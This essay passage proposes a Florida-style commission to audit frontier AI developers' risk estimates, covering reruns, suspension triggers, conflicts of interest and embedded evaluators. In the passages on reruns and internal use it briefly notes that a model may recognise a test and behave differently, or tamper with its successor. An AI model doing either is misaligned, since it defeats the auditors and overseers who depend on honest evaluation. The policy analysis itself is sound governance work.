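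In a supervised rerun, the auditors would watch the developer repeat the benchmark test on the version that customers will use. They would learn more from this than from repeating the multiplication, which takes seconds. They would also have to keep the software around the model, known as a harness, the same. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

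A rerun would prove less for an AI model than it does for a hurricane model in Florida. A hurricane model calculates the same losses during an audit as at any other time, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently, so auditors would also need records of ordinary use.

**Disputed secrets.** Suppose the auditors find a trick that defeats the safeguards, and the developer wants to remove it from their report. Under Florida's sealed-envelope rule, the commissioners would at least see the passage. But that rule is meant to protect a company's property, and a working attack is dangerous no matter who owns it, so the commission would need stricter security. Someone other than the developer should decide whether publication is too dangerous, because the developer could cite public safety to hide an embarrassing result.

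The commissioners would vote on whether each standard was met. For example, they would decide whether the developer had justified its success rate and whether the tested version matched the one to be released. Acceptance would mean that the estimate was good enough for a stated purpose. The commissioners would not rule on whether the risk was acceptable, just as Florida's commission does not approve insurance rates.

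Suppose a separate regulator permits at most $250 million of additional expected harm. The estimate of $196 million is below the limit, but three of the eight combinations of multipliers produce estimates above it, the highest being $472 million. The regulator would have to decide in advance whether the limit applies to the average or to a bad case. If it decided after seeing the results, the developer would have a reason to argue for the average.

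**Suspension.** Three months later, the developer lets the model work on a task for several days without supervision. The average multiplier for the success rate rises to 1.8, and the additional harm rises to about $275 million. The increase is far more than the 1 percent change in a loss cost that leads to a Type III suspension in Florida. Because the estimate for AI could be wrong by half, a larger percentage would work better, along with a list of events that always require a new review, such as further training or the failure of a safeguard.

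The list should include discoveries by outsiders. If criminals found a way around the safeguards, the estimate would be wrong even though the developer had changed nothing. Florida's three types do not cover that situation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

#### There is no long record of losses

Florida can compare hurricane models with 125 years of landfalls and millions of insurance policies. AI modelers could use incident reports, near misses and controlled experiments that measure how much AI helps people carry out an attack. For frequent crimes such as ransomware, they could also compare predicted losses with actual losses each year, though police action and better defenses affect those losses too.

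None of these can confirm the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 10 percent a year, there would be a 73 percent chance of three years without one. A commission could check whether a developer's reasoning was consistent and its evidence was real, but it should not call the developer's estimate of that probability accurate.

#### Developers are modeling their own products

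A hurricane modeler can gain from pleasing insurers, but an AI developer has a much more direct interest in a low estimate because it is assessing the risk of its own product, and the result affects whether it can use or sell that product.

Public money for the reviewers would help. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) cites credit rating agencies as a warning. In the 1970s they began charging the companies whose securities they rated, and a congressional inquiry later blamed them for the financial collapse of 2008. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, but to work that way it has to find money elsewhere. Anthropic is directly paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet, as 春夏冬 reported.

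A public body could also build its own risk model, like Florida's public hurricane model, and compare its estimates with the developers'. It would still depend on developers for test results and usage records. Even if a law required developers to provide this information, outsiders would be less familiar with a new system than the people who trained it.

#### The causes adapt

Hurricanes are unaffected by attempts to model them, but criminals look for new methods when a safeguard blocks the old ones, and AI systems may behave differently when tested. Past frequencies can therefore mislead in AI risk models even when the data are good.

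US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on risk models has a related weakness. It requires independent validation, continuing monitoring and comparison with outcomes, but *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that the guidance largely assumes a validated model will remain stable between reviews. Red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, could partly replace Florida's comparison with past storms. However, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a correct forecast because the next attacker may be more skilled.

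According to 春夏冬, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to safeguards. The evaluators also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. An estimate based on a model's limits can become outdated as soon as the model improves.

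#### Models change faster than the review

A Florida acceptance lasts about two years. If AI capabilities kept growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, they would advance almost as much in two years as they previously did in four. An AI commission could use shorter acceptances and place permanent auditors inside each company. It could also review companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of such reviews with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

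Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason not to wait for a release. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, for example if the model tampers with its successor. Florida's two months' notice and four-day visit would come too late to address those risks. The commission could vote on the developer's method of estimating risk every year or two, and let auditors check each new model against it. This would save time but weaken the vote, because the commissioners would approve a method before knowing how it would perform on the next model.

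#### Few independent experts exist

Florida hires auditors from established fields such as meteorology and structural engineering. AI evaluation is a new field, and one evaluator, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Commissioners could come from neighboring fields, including statistics, computer security and nuclear safety. A waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it would reduce conflicts of interest but shrink an already small pool of candidates. Florida's commission has five empty seats, so reserving places for experts does not guarantee that they will be filled.

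Concentrating knowledge in a few evaluators also makes them targets. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Leaving documents at the modeling organization, as Florida does, would reduce this danger, and giving embedded evaluators company-owned equipment can also reduce it.

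#### No rate filing compels developers to take part

Hurricane modelers submit to Florida's review because their customers, the insurers, need accepted models for rate filings. No comparable requirement leads an AI developer's customers to ask for an accepted risk estimate.

A legislature could create that demand by allowing hospitals, banks and public agencies to buy advanced AI only from developers whose estimates a commission had accepted. Liability insurers could also ask for accepted estimates, but they may prefer to exclude the largest AI risks. Neither measure would affect a model that a developer uses only internally. To cover such models, the law would have to make acceptance a condition of internal use, a much greater power than Florida has given its commission.
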